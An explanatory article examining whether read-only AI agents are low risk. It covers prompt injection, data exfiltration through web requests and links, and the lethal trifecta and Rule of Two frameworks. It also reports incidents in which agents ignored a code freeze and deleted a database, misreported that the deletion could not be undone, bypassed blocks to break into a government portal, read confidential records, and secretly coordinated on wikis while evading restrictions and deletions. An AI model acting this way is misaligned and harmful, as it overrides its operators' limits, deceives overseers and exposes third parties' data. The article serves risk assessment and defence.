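# Are read-only and observation-only AI agents low risk?

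## What read-only agents are and why they are thought safe

A read-only AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to look up information on its own but has no permission to change what it finds. Its tools open files, search a mailbox, fetch web pages or query a database, and its output is text, such as a summary, answer or plan. An observation-only agent is a read-only agent that watches a stream, such as a computer screen, without waiting for a request each time. Companies and public bodies often treat both as the cautious way to start using AI agents, since a program that cannot delete, pay or send anything appears to have few ways to do damage.

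### Agents, tools and permissions

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026, describes agents as usually planning and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. An agent is built around a large language model (LLM), which can only produce text on its own and so acts through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a short structured request, such as the name of a search tool and the words to search for. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, the text from which the model produces its next output. That output is either another request or an answer, and a long task may repeat this loop dozens of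 times before the user sees anything.

Permissions apply when the surrounding software runs a tool. Read access lets the tool retrieve information from a system, while write access lets it create, alter, delete or send something outside the agent's own working memory. Withholding a permission is much firmer than telling the model not to change anything, because the software refuses the call whatever the model has written. In its May 2026 revision of the framework, IMDA likewise advises organisations to enforce human approval through system-level controls, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

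A read-only agent may still work with very little supervision. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it chooses its own steps. Its examples include a software engineering agent with a small action-space but high autonomy, which can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot write to files or reach external systems.

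Three common agents serve as examples. A mail summariser reads new messages, searches older ones for context and gives its user a digest. It has no tool for sending or deleting messages. A web research agent takes a question, searches the web, reads pages and writes up what it found. A coding agent in planning mode studies a software project before anyone changes it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has such a mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to explore, and writes a plan. The software blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made the option to bypass permission checks available.

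### The argument for low risk

Read-only agents are thought to be low risk because, without write access, they cannot delete files, make payments or send messages. Their mistakes can appear only in the text they produce, which has no effect until someone acts on it, and a person who reads it first can catch them. On this argument, the worst outcome is a bad document, so an organisation can let the agent read widely without approving each step.

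Much of this is right. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five foreign partner agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In another scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. Without write access, both attacks would fail at the last step, even if the attacker had completely fooled the model, whereas better training and filters would only make them less likely.

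Official guidance therefore treats the distinction between read and write access as important. IMDA's January text lists whether an agent can only read data and systems, or can also modify them, among the factors that determine how severe a failure would be. It also advises organisations not to grant agents write access to tables in sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it. The May revision adds that an agent that can only read from a database "cannot impact the database". The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce, and they recommend separate roles for agents that read and agents that act.

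Product makers state the claim more strongly. The documentation of Continue, a coding tool, says users of its read-only planning mode can "access files, search, and analyze without risk". Airbyte, a data-integration company, calls an agent's query to a customer database "read-only and low-risk" and contrasts it with sending an email. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, puts systems in "read-only or advisory mode" on the lowest of four levels, which it labels "No agency", but it also requires that a human start these systems and that they follow fixed execution paths. A research agent that decides which page to open next does not follow a fixed path, so the AWS classification gives less support to the belief that read-only agents are low risk than its label suggests.

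Neither government document goes as far as Continue. IMDA lists access to sensitive data and access to external systems as factors separate from whether an agent can read or write. It says an agent that needs personal customer data creates a risk of leaking that data, whether or not it can edit a record. By this standard, Airbyte's query scores low on one factor and high on another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their examples of overly broad permissions include one that involves only read access, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the user who asked.

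### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harms to information by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that the information is correct and nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means that the people who need a system or its data can use them.

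The argument for low risk concerns integrity and availability. An agent that cannot write cannot corrupt a customer record or take down a service by deleting its database. But reading also uses resources, and IMDA warns that an agent can disrupt an external system by making too many requests. Removing write access also protects only the integrity of stored data. The agent's answer can still be false when every record is intact. IMDA gives the example of an agent that hallucinates (makes up) an inventory figure, which leads other agents in the supply chain to order too much or too little stock. The first agent needs no write access to cause this. The argument relies on a person checking the agent's text, but in IMDA's example the text goes straight to another machine.

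The argument omits confidentiality. Confidentiality restricts who can read data, so an agent that passes what it has read to the wrong person has already done the harm, even if no file has changed. IMDA treats reversibility as a question about agents that can modify data or systems, but a company cannot recall a leaked table the way it can restore a deleted one from a backup.

### Prompt injection

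An agent may leak information because it doesn't recognise that the information is sensitive, or because someone, not necessarily its user, instructed it to.

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads text in a web page or other content and follows it as an instruction. For example, if the author of a pancake recipe page adds a line in small print asking AI assistants to finish with a fact about otters, a web research agent asked to summarise the recipe may well do so. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), explains that language models cannot reliably tell instructions apart by their origin, because the user's request and the web page reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs text that a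 visitor typed into a form as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is normally the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing something that its maker forbids.

An attacker who knows a user's email address can reach that user's mail summariser by sending an email, without breaking into anything. Security writers call such emails untrusted content, a term for any text or images that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have created.

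Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness in all LLMs. In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote only that strong controls on inputs "can partially mitigate" many common risks. Careful designers therefore assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and limit what the agent could do afterwards.

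### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for agent design. The three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker, a step security specialists call exfiltration. If the agent lacks any one of the three, the theft fails.

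The list does not include write access. Willison counts any web request as "external communication", including one that loads an image, and even a link that the agent shows to the user and the user clicks. A web request goes to the site owner's server, and the address requested can contain almost any text. If an agent opens an address on an attacker's site that ends in the user's bank balance, the attacker can read the balance in the server's log, even though the agent only fetched a page. A tool for reading the web is therefore also an outbound channel, a route by which information can leave. Researchers have demonstrated data theft through such channels in many commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Willison reports that vendors usually responded by closing the channel.

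Meta took up Willison's idea and widened it from theft to other harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, its rule states, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

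If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not run autonomously, and a human or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Property C is the important one for read-only agents because an agent has it if it can either change state or communicate. An agent without write access cannot change state, but it still has property C if it can communicate.

| Agent | Untrusted content [A] | Private data [B] | External communication [C] |
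|---|---|---|---|
| Mail summariser | Yes: anyone can send an email | Yes: the inbox | Only if its answers can load images or contain links |
| Web research agent | Yes: the pages it opens | Only if the user connects mail or files, or includes private details in the question | Yes: it sends requests to arbitrary addresses |
| Coding agent in planning mode | If the project contains outside code or strangers' bug reports | Yes: source code, and sometimes passwords | If its commands or connected tools can reach the network |

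The mail summariser stays within both rules as long as its answers appear as plain text and give data no way to leave. It is then an [AB] agent, and without a send tool it cannot carry out the last step of Meta's example attack, in which a mail assistant forwards the inbox to the attacker. If the mail program loads images from addresses in the summary, the same agent has the whole trifecta.

Withholding write access does less to make the research agent safe. Meta classes a comparable design as [AC], and that design is safe because it lacks private data. The browser runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without the user's logged-in sessions, and the agent gets little private information beyond the question itself. If that agent is connected to a mailbox, it has all three properties, even though it still cannot alter messages. Meta does allow a one-way switch within a session, where the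 agent browses first, then loses external communication before it opens internal systems.

The coding agent could have almost any combination of these properties, depending on its setup. It has only property B if it works on a project that trusted colleagues wrote, on a machine without a network connection. If it also reads bug reports from the public and can run commands that reach the internet, it has everything an attacker needs. In Claude Code's planning mode, a second model can review shell commands before they run, but Anthropic says this check "does not guarantee safety".

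Both rules deal with attackers. Meta says its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes and hallucinations, and it counts misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection. That ranking probably does not hold in general. A read-only agent can give a wrong drug dose as easily as wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and the difference in harm comes from what the reader does with the answer.

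### Four questions about any read-only agent

How much protection a missing write permission gives depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does reading change anything? The argument for low risk assumes a clean line between retrieving and altering. A tool with a read-only label may still have effects on the system it reads, and then the first step of the argument fails.
2. What can leave? Web requests, images, links and the displayed answer are all possible outbound channels, and an agent may have several of them without a single tool for sending.
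3. What can the agent read? Its read scope, everything it has permission to read, sets the upper limit on what it can disclose. It also determines whether strangers can place instructions in front of it.
4. Who acts on the output? The check by a human reader protects only where a person does read the text, has the means to notice an error and is free to disregard the advice. Another agent with write access may take that person's place.

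## A deleted database and records read without permission

If the argument for low risk holds, accidents should be much milder when an agent cannot write. A rough test is to compare accidents in which agents changed data with those in which they read it without permission. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In 2026, agents being tested by AI companies read confidential records at Indian organisations, and an OpenAI agent broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had certified the 2026 agents as read-only, and the one in Australia also wrote to a server. The two 2026 cases show what unauthorised reading can lead to, but not how often a properly restricted agent would read records without permission.

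### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business-software community SaaStr, used it to make a web app around a database of executive contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post that quotes an article giving the company's side, describes an app built entirely on Replit, including its database. Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days.

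The agent could therefore run commands on the production database, which holds the live records. Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", during which nothing in production was to change, and he repeated the instruction several times, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. But the freeze did not change the agent's permissions. It ran commands that wiped the data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

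Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly. The AI Incident Database dates it to 18 July 2025, and The Stack reproduces a post he published about it that day. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it "ran database commands without permission", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the missing records confirmed the deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that returns a whole project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. Rolling back does discard everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

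Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post on X and announced changes. Replit began to separate each project's development database, where the agent tries things out, from its production database. Masad also promised staging environments (rehearsal copies of a live app), an update that makes the agent search Replit's documentation, and a mode limited to planning and chat, so users could discuss a project with the agent without risking their code.

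### What a read-only credential would have blocked

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder access a system. Database software attaches permissions to each credential, so a program that connects with a read-only credential can retrieve records but not change them.

With such a credential for the production database, the model would still have produced a delete command despite the freeze, but the database would have returned an error and all the records would have remained. Lemkin would have seen the failed command in a log.

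A read-only credential would have done less to prevent the agent's false statements. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent also produced fake data and fabricated test results. The credential would have stopped it from writing invented records to the database, but it could still have reported invented test results and given wrong advice about the rollback in the chat. Lemkin could have lost his data permanently by believing that advice, which a read-only agent could also give.

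Lemkin also could not have withheld write access altogether, because he was using the agent to build an app. Separating the two databases lets the agent write to a copy whose loss would not matter much. The chat-only mode is stricter and resembles Claude Code's planning mode. Neither change by itself limits what the agent can read, so if the development copy contains the real contact details of 1,200 executives, the agent can still see them.

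### Records read at Indian organisations

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, disclosed that AI agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), which draws on reports in TechCrunch and The Hindu, gives the fullest account. More than one AI company had reported such cases to CERT-In. The companies had been running their models on the open internet for research and evaluation, and the agents exceeded what their tasks authorised.

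The agents read business records that included personal data and confidential material. They got in because organisations had left login details and connection settings where outsiders could find them, or had given cloud accounts wider permissions than necessary. An agent that finds a working login doesn't have to break in, and the system is unlikely to flag its access as abnormal.

None of the organisations noticed the access. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) reports that every case came to light only when the AI company disclosed it after an internal review. The Hindu, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, partly credits CERT-In's own search for such behaviour. In both accounts, the organisations learned of the access from someone else. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) also notes that the AI companies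 came forward voluntarily, so the discovery depended on companies reporting their own models.

CERT-In named neither the AI companies nor the organisations, so outsiders cannot work out how long each organisation went without knowing, or how many people's records the agents read. Deccan Chronicle calls CERT-In's notice a critical alert, which suggests the agency took the matter seriously, but the reports describe no later misuse of the data.

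### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is much better documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password.

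The researchers had asked the agent to look things up. A manager might well give a read-only agent the same task. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks.

OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Albanese also mentioned files written to the internal server. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the system "has not been in any way compromised", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That is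 hard to reconcile with the server following an outsider's instructions and storing its file, even if the file did no damage.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The public heard on 24 September, 97 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems, including the portal.

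Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual medical data. But Albanese called the incident and the late notice unacceptable, set up a taskforce, and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Removing write access from the agent's tools might not have prevented this. The agent reached the portal by sending requests over the internet, which any web research agent must be able to do, and the server carried them out. Removing the internet connection was a more direct remedy. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

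### Detection, reversibility and the number of people affected

| | Replit deletion | Indian records | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered it | The customer | Mainly the AI companies | OpenAI |
| Time until the victim knew | Same day | Not public | About 12 weeks |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, from a checkpoint | No, though the AI companies can delete their copies | No, though Services Australia can fix the weakness |
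| People affected | Over 1,200 executives in the lost records | Unknown | None known |

Deletion and unauthorised reading differ most in how easily they are detected. People who depend on deleted data notice the loss when they next need it. Reading leaves the original in place and everything running. The only trace is a line in an access log, which looks much like any other if the agent used a valid login. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who argues that if a leading AI company cannot see its own agent probing another system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

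Writing to a database can be as hard to notice as reading from it. An agent that changes one figure in a thousand records, or adds plausible false ones, may go undetected for longer than an agent that reads them all, and by the time someone finds the errors, the backups may contain them too. The fake data in the Replit case could have led to this kind of accident if Lemkin had relied on it. Withholding write access prevents undetected corruption of stored data as well as obvious deletions, and the corruption is probably harder to repair.

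The Replit deletion was also easier to reverse, but only because a checkpoint existed. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file does permanent damage, and Vanlightly describes Google's Gemini CLI deleting a user's files a few days after the Replit incident. Backups do not help when an agent reads records without permission. The AI companies in the Indian cases can delete whatever their agents copied, but the organisations would have to trust that they had done so.

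The available figures do not show that reading is worse than deletion. Only the deletion has a firm figure. The Medicare breach exposed nobody's personal information as far as investigators know, and the Indian total could be small or very large. These cases were also about as mild as unauthorised reading gets, because the readers were models under test at companies that later reported themselves. A fraudster with the same records would do far more harm, and the victims would be no quicker to notice.

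### Unauthorised reading as a data breach

Under European law, a personal data breach can occur without any damage to the data. Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines such a breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". A breach has therefore occurred once someone without authority has seen the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, accordingly treats breaches of confidentiality as a separate type from breaches of integrity and availability.

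The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list "loss of control over their personal data" among the damage that people can suffer from a breach. Once a stranger has read a patient's file, the patient can no longer decide who knows about the illness, even if the stranger never uses the information.

Who must be told about a breach depends on the risk of harm. Unless a risk to people is unlikely, the organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. An organisation that cannot detect an agent reading records without permission therefore has no deadline until somebody tells it about the breach.

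The GDPR may not have applied to any of the three incidents, since none is known to have involved an organisation or people in the EU. Reading personal data at Indian organisations would still meet its definition of a breach. The Replit deletion would too, because it destroyed data about named executives, and European regulators count even a temporary loss of availability as a breach. The Medicare case probably would not, because statistics that identify nobody are not personal data. Breaking into the portal could still be an offence under other laws.

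The definition does require a breach of security. An agent that reads only what its operator allows can still harm people without such a breach, for instance by working out who someone is from public information.

### What incident counts can show

Three cases are too few to show which kind of accident is more common, and the larger collections help little. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, refers to 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, but that headline figure does not separate reading from writing. Cyera also has a commercial interest in a high number, because it sells products for protecting data from AI agents.

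OpenAI had published 19 incidents involving its own agents by 16 October 2026. The list, as Forlini describes it, does not sort them into reading and writing either, though individual entries can be classified that way. In one, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI rated the hospital download as critical, along with a case in which a model accessed and changed internal systems, but it did not rate the payment as critical. Its severity ratings evidently do not match the distinction between reading and writing.

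These 19 cases come from one company's review of its own tests. Most date from May or June, and OpenAI typically discovered or disclosed them months later, so the concentration in those months may reflect where reviewers looked as much as when agents misbehaved. Automated checks can also miss unauthorised reading. In the hospital case, the model grading the agent marked some of the agent's responses correct and did not consistently flag the unauthorised reading.

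Any count of known incidents is likely to overrepresent those in which an agent changed or deleted data. A customer who loses a database will complain in public, as Lemkin did, but the Indian organisations didn't know about the unauthorised reading until someone told them. A list with many deletions and few unauthorised readings would therefore be weak evidence that agents seldom read what they shouldn't.

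## Web requests that change websites: the German wiki incident

The web has no general equivalent of a database's read-only credential. An agent that only fetches web pages changes nothing as long as every website it visits just sends back the page. Most websites work this way, but in 2005 a Google program that fetched pages in advance deleted people's accounts, and in 2026 OpenAI agents with web access intended only for reading wrote thousands of messages on a German wiki.

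### GET, POST and "safe" requests

Browsers and web servers communicate using a standard called HTTP. When someone clicks a link, the browser sends the server a request consisting mainly of an address and a method, which is the type of request. The method for a link is GET, which is used to fetch whatever is currently at that address. When someone submits a form, the browser usually sends a POST request, which carries the form's contents for the server to process. On a library's website, for example, opening a book's catalogue page would normally send a GET request, and renewing a loan would send a POST request.

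The current version of the standard is RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022). It classes a method as "safe" if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so that a program using it neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. GET is a safe method and POST is not. This distinction lets a search engine's crawler follow every link it finds without understanding what each one is for.

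But GET is safe only by convention. Website owners decide how their software responds to requests, and HTTP cannot stop it from deleting a record when it receives a GET request. Fielding gives the example of a link to an address ending in "page?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to disable such an action for GET requests, but nobody enforces this. A tool that sends only GET requests therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a read-only database credential, although a product may describe both as read-only.

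### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released a trial version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. If a page contained a "delete" link, the accelerator could fetch that too. Hicks reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (2005) that a few customers of the software company 37signals complained that their accounts had disappeared. The company traced the deletions to the accelerator and blocked it within 30 minutes of working out the cause. Hicks also describes a programmer who could not stay signed in to his Apple email, apparently because the accelerator kept fetching the sign-out link.

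The customers had signed in to their accounts, so the websites treated the accelerator's requests as the customers' own. Confirmation boxes asking "Are you sure?" did not help, because the accelerator ignored them, as the programmer Ian Bicking pointed out at the time in *Breaking the Web We Have*.

Google had tried to avoid this problem. Marissa Mayer, then its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because links that perform an action usually have one. The deletions at 37signals suggest that this rule missed some links that perform actions, and Mayer accepted that Google might have to redesign it.

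Nobody had attacked the users or asked the accelerator to delete anything. It followed links without regard to their meaning. A language model can read the word "delete" and leave the link alone, so this particular accident is less likely with an AI agent. However, a model can also work out that a link will change something and open it for that reason.

### Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before AI agents began writing on it on 24 May 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents were working on timed tasks that required several rounds of looking things up on the web. Researchers later counted about 18,000 posts, about 17,000 of them on DseWiki, under more than 3,700 names.

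Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the researchers think OpenAI had allowed the agents to search the web for answers but not to post anything. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) attributes the incident to old wiki software that saved changes requested through a link.

The agents used the wiki to pass answers and sources to one another, probably because they had little time. Some also tried to predict the next questions, and they exchanged advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. An evaluator who thought each agent was doing its own research would have got misleading results. The wiki also gave the agents a way to send out information that anyone on the internet could read.

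A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started deleting them. The agents still made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, by Willison's account, and put up backup copies of pages once they detected the deletions. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

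The public learned of this on 4 September, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report. They had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Their evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and many of the agents had given themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher". The next day, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own in what it called the "wiki incident". It said it had treated their behaviour as a matter for research publications, not as a security incident to announce.

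The damage was modest. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Satter and Seetharaman compare the posts to spam and report that the wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. They also report that the researchers found attempts to tamper with the website itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London regards as attempted hacking. OpenAI rejects that description.

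The restriction on posting probably limited the damage. On most modern websites, a program that can send only GET requests cannot publish a comment, open an account or buy anything. Many of the places where the agents left messages were old and obscure, which suggests the agents could not easily post elsewhere. With ordinary write access, they could have used almost any busy forum, and many more people would have had to clean up after them.

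### Other websites and open questions

Within days, volunteers found similar messages on other sites. Six groups of investigators told Reuters about more than 10 other sites, with individual counts as high as 23. They looked for text that also appeared on the German wiki, similar usernames, and the same obscure questions, such as one about the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up in 2008.

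These links are less certain than OpenAI's connection to DseWiki. Most of the discoveries consist of only a handful of posts, and investigators have not traced most of the sites to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. NDTV quotes OpenAI's statement as referring to "several internet sites", but Axios found that the company had specifically acknowledged only the German wiki.

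OpenAI has not publicly explained why its agents used other people's sites as message boards, and it is unclear how they all came to use DseWiki. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced the choice of wiki, so that later agents had already learned where to look. It is also unclear when OpenAI found out. The visits from its network on 21 June suggest that some employees knew by then, and US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the company about the date in a letter on 9 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived.

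### Edits and server load at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites for OpenAI's agents and published its findings on 5 October. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the foundation believes agents operated by OpenAI made unapproved edits, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent heavy traffic to its servers. Nearly all the edits were tests on pages that general readers do not see. Others changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers these potentially malicious. Wikipedia accepts edits by bots if their operators disclose them and get approval from the site's editors (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). It is unclear what permissions these agents had, so their edits are weaker evidence about read-only access than the posts on DseWiki are.

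The traffic is more relevant because it came largely from retrieving information. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the agents sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and ran hundreds of thousands of queries on the Wikidata Query Service. That service lets anyone search Wikidata, a free database of facts connected to Wikipedia. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the foundation thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage on 13 May, when half of all outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

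If the foundation is right, agents made a public service less available by reading from it. No single query would have been a problem, since the service exists to answer queries. But Januschewsky stresses that the foundation said only that the agents may have contributed to the outage. By mid-October, OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own, and it had investigated but been unable to verify that they played a part. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

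Wikimedia still had to pay for the servers and for the staff time spent tracing the traffic. Bots were already a growing expense, and in 2025 the foundation reported that they accounted for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. That figure covers all bots, most of which have nothing to do with AI agents exceeding their instructions.

### What opening a link can do or reveal

Read-only agents can also cause smaller side effects, commonly by opening links in emails. Many emails contain a link that confirms an address, accepts an invitation or unsubscribes the reader from a mailing list, and on some sites a single GET request completes the action. If a mail summariser opens every link to find out what a message is about, it may confirm a registration that the user never wanted. It may also use up a link that works only once, such as one for signing in or resetting a password, and the user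 will then get an error message.

Meta recommends running web research agents in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. Such a sandbox would have prevented the deletions at 37signals, because the accelerator would not have been logged in as the customer. It gives less protection with email links, which often contain a long code that identifies the recipient and so work for anyone who opens them. Careful website owners put a button on the linked page, so that only a POST request completes the action.

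Reading the web also reveals what the reader is interested in. Suppose a company is secretly considering buying a competitor, and an employee asks a research agent to look into it. The agent may search for the competitor's debts, its patents, and the merger rules in its country. The search engine receives these queries, and the competitor's website may record a series of visits from the company's network. Each request is part of doing the job well, and nobody has tricked the agent. An attacker can also steal private data through web requests by making an agent put the data in the addresses it opens, as researchers did in the ShadowLeak attack.

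Such requests can become visible to many people besides a website's owner. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded tens of thousands of requests linked to the agents. Anyone could see the agents' queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key on the page.

Fielding warns about putting sensitive information in web addresses and suggests that websites in some cases use POST instead, which sends the information in the body of the request. The website still receives the information, but POST keeps it out of the address, which other systems may record. Anyone who restricts an agent to GET requests therefore also blocks this more private way of searching.

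### Are the websites at fault?

One defence of reading agents is that the websites broke the rules. In 2005 the web developer Jason Lefkowitz argued in *Google Web Accelerator == Pitiless Enforcer of Web Design Patterns* that Google had followed the standard and that developers had to fix their sites. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded that a deletion should technically use a button instead of a link. The current standard supports this defence because it makes the site's owner responsible for preventing GET requests from triggering unsafe actions.

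Under the less strict rule in force in 2005, GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything other than retrieve information, wording that permits exceptions for good reasons. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, first argued that putting delete links behind a login was a reasonable exception. He changed his mind after readers pointed out that a malicious web page could make a signed-in user's browser open the same links. The sites had therefore been vulnerable before Google released the accelerator. Willison also learned that switching to POST would not stop this attack by itself.

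Bicking disagreed with blaming the websites. He thought a tool has to work with the web as it exists, and that a tool is broken if it breaks sites that worked before. This principle is more useful for anyone deploying an agent, because showing that a website was at fault does not restore a customer's deleted account. It applies even more strongly to old wikis, which may have no one left to update their software. By 2026, developers had also known for at least 21 years that some sites changed data in response to GET requests.

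The defence fits the accelerator much better than it fits OpenAI's agents. Under the standard, a program is not accountable for side effects that it "did not request". The accelerator was fetching pages and caused the deletions by accident, but the agents on DseWiki requested the edits thousands of times to leave messages. Helmut Leitner, who provides hosting for the wiki, told Reuters that responsibility lies with the people and organisations behind the AI. The defence does not cover the load on Wikimedia either, because under the standard, only "reasonable use" is expected to be free of unusual burdens.

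### Restricting how an agent reads the web

The simplest restriction is to let an agent send GET requests and block POST. This stops most purchases, posts and form submissions, and an organisation can apply it to the whole web at once. It fails on any site where GET requests make changes. It can also block reading, because some sites use POST for long or complicated searches. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes a new type of request that carries its contents as POST does but is explicitly meant not to change anything. A filter could then allow complex searches while still blocking POST, but websites would have to support the method, and the protection would still depend on their following the standard.

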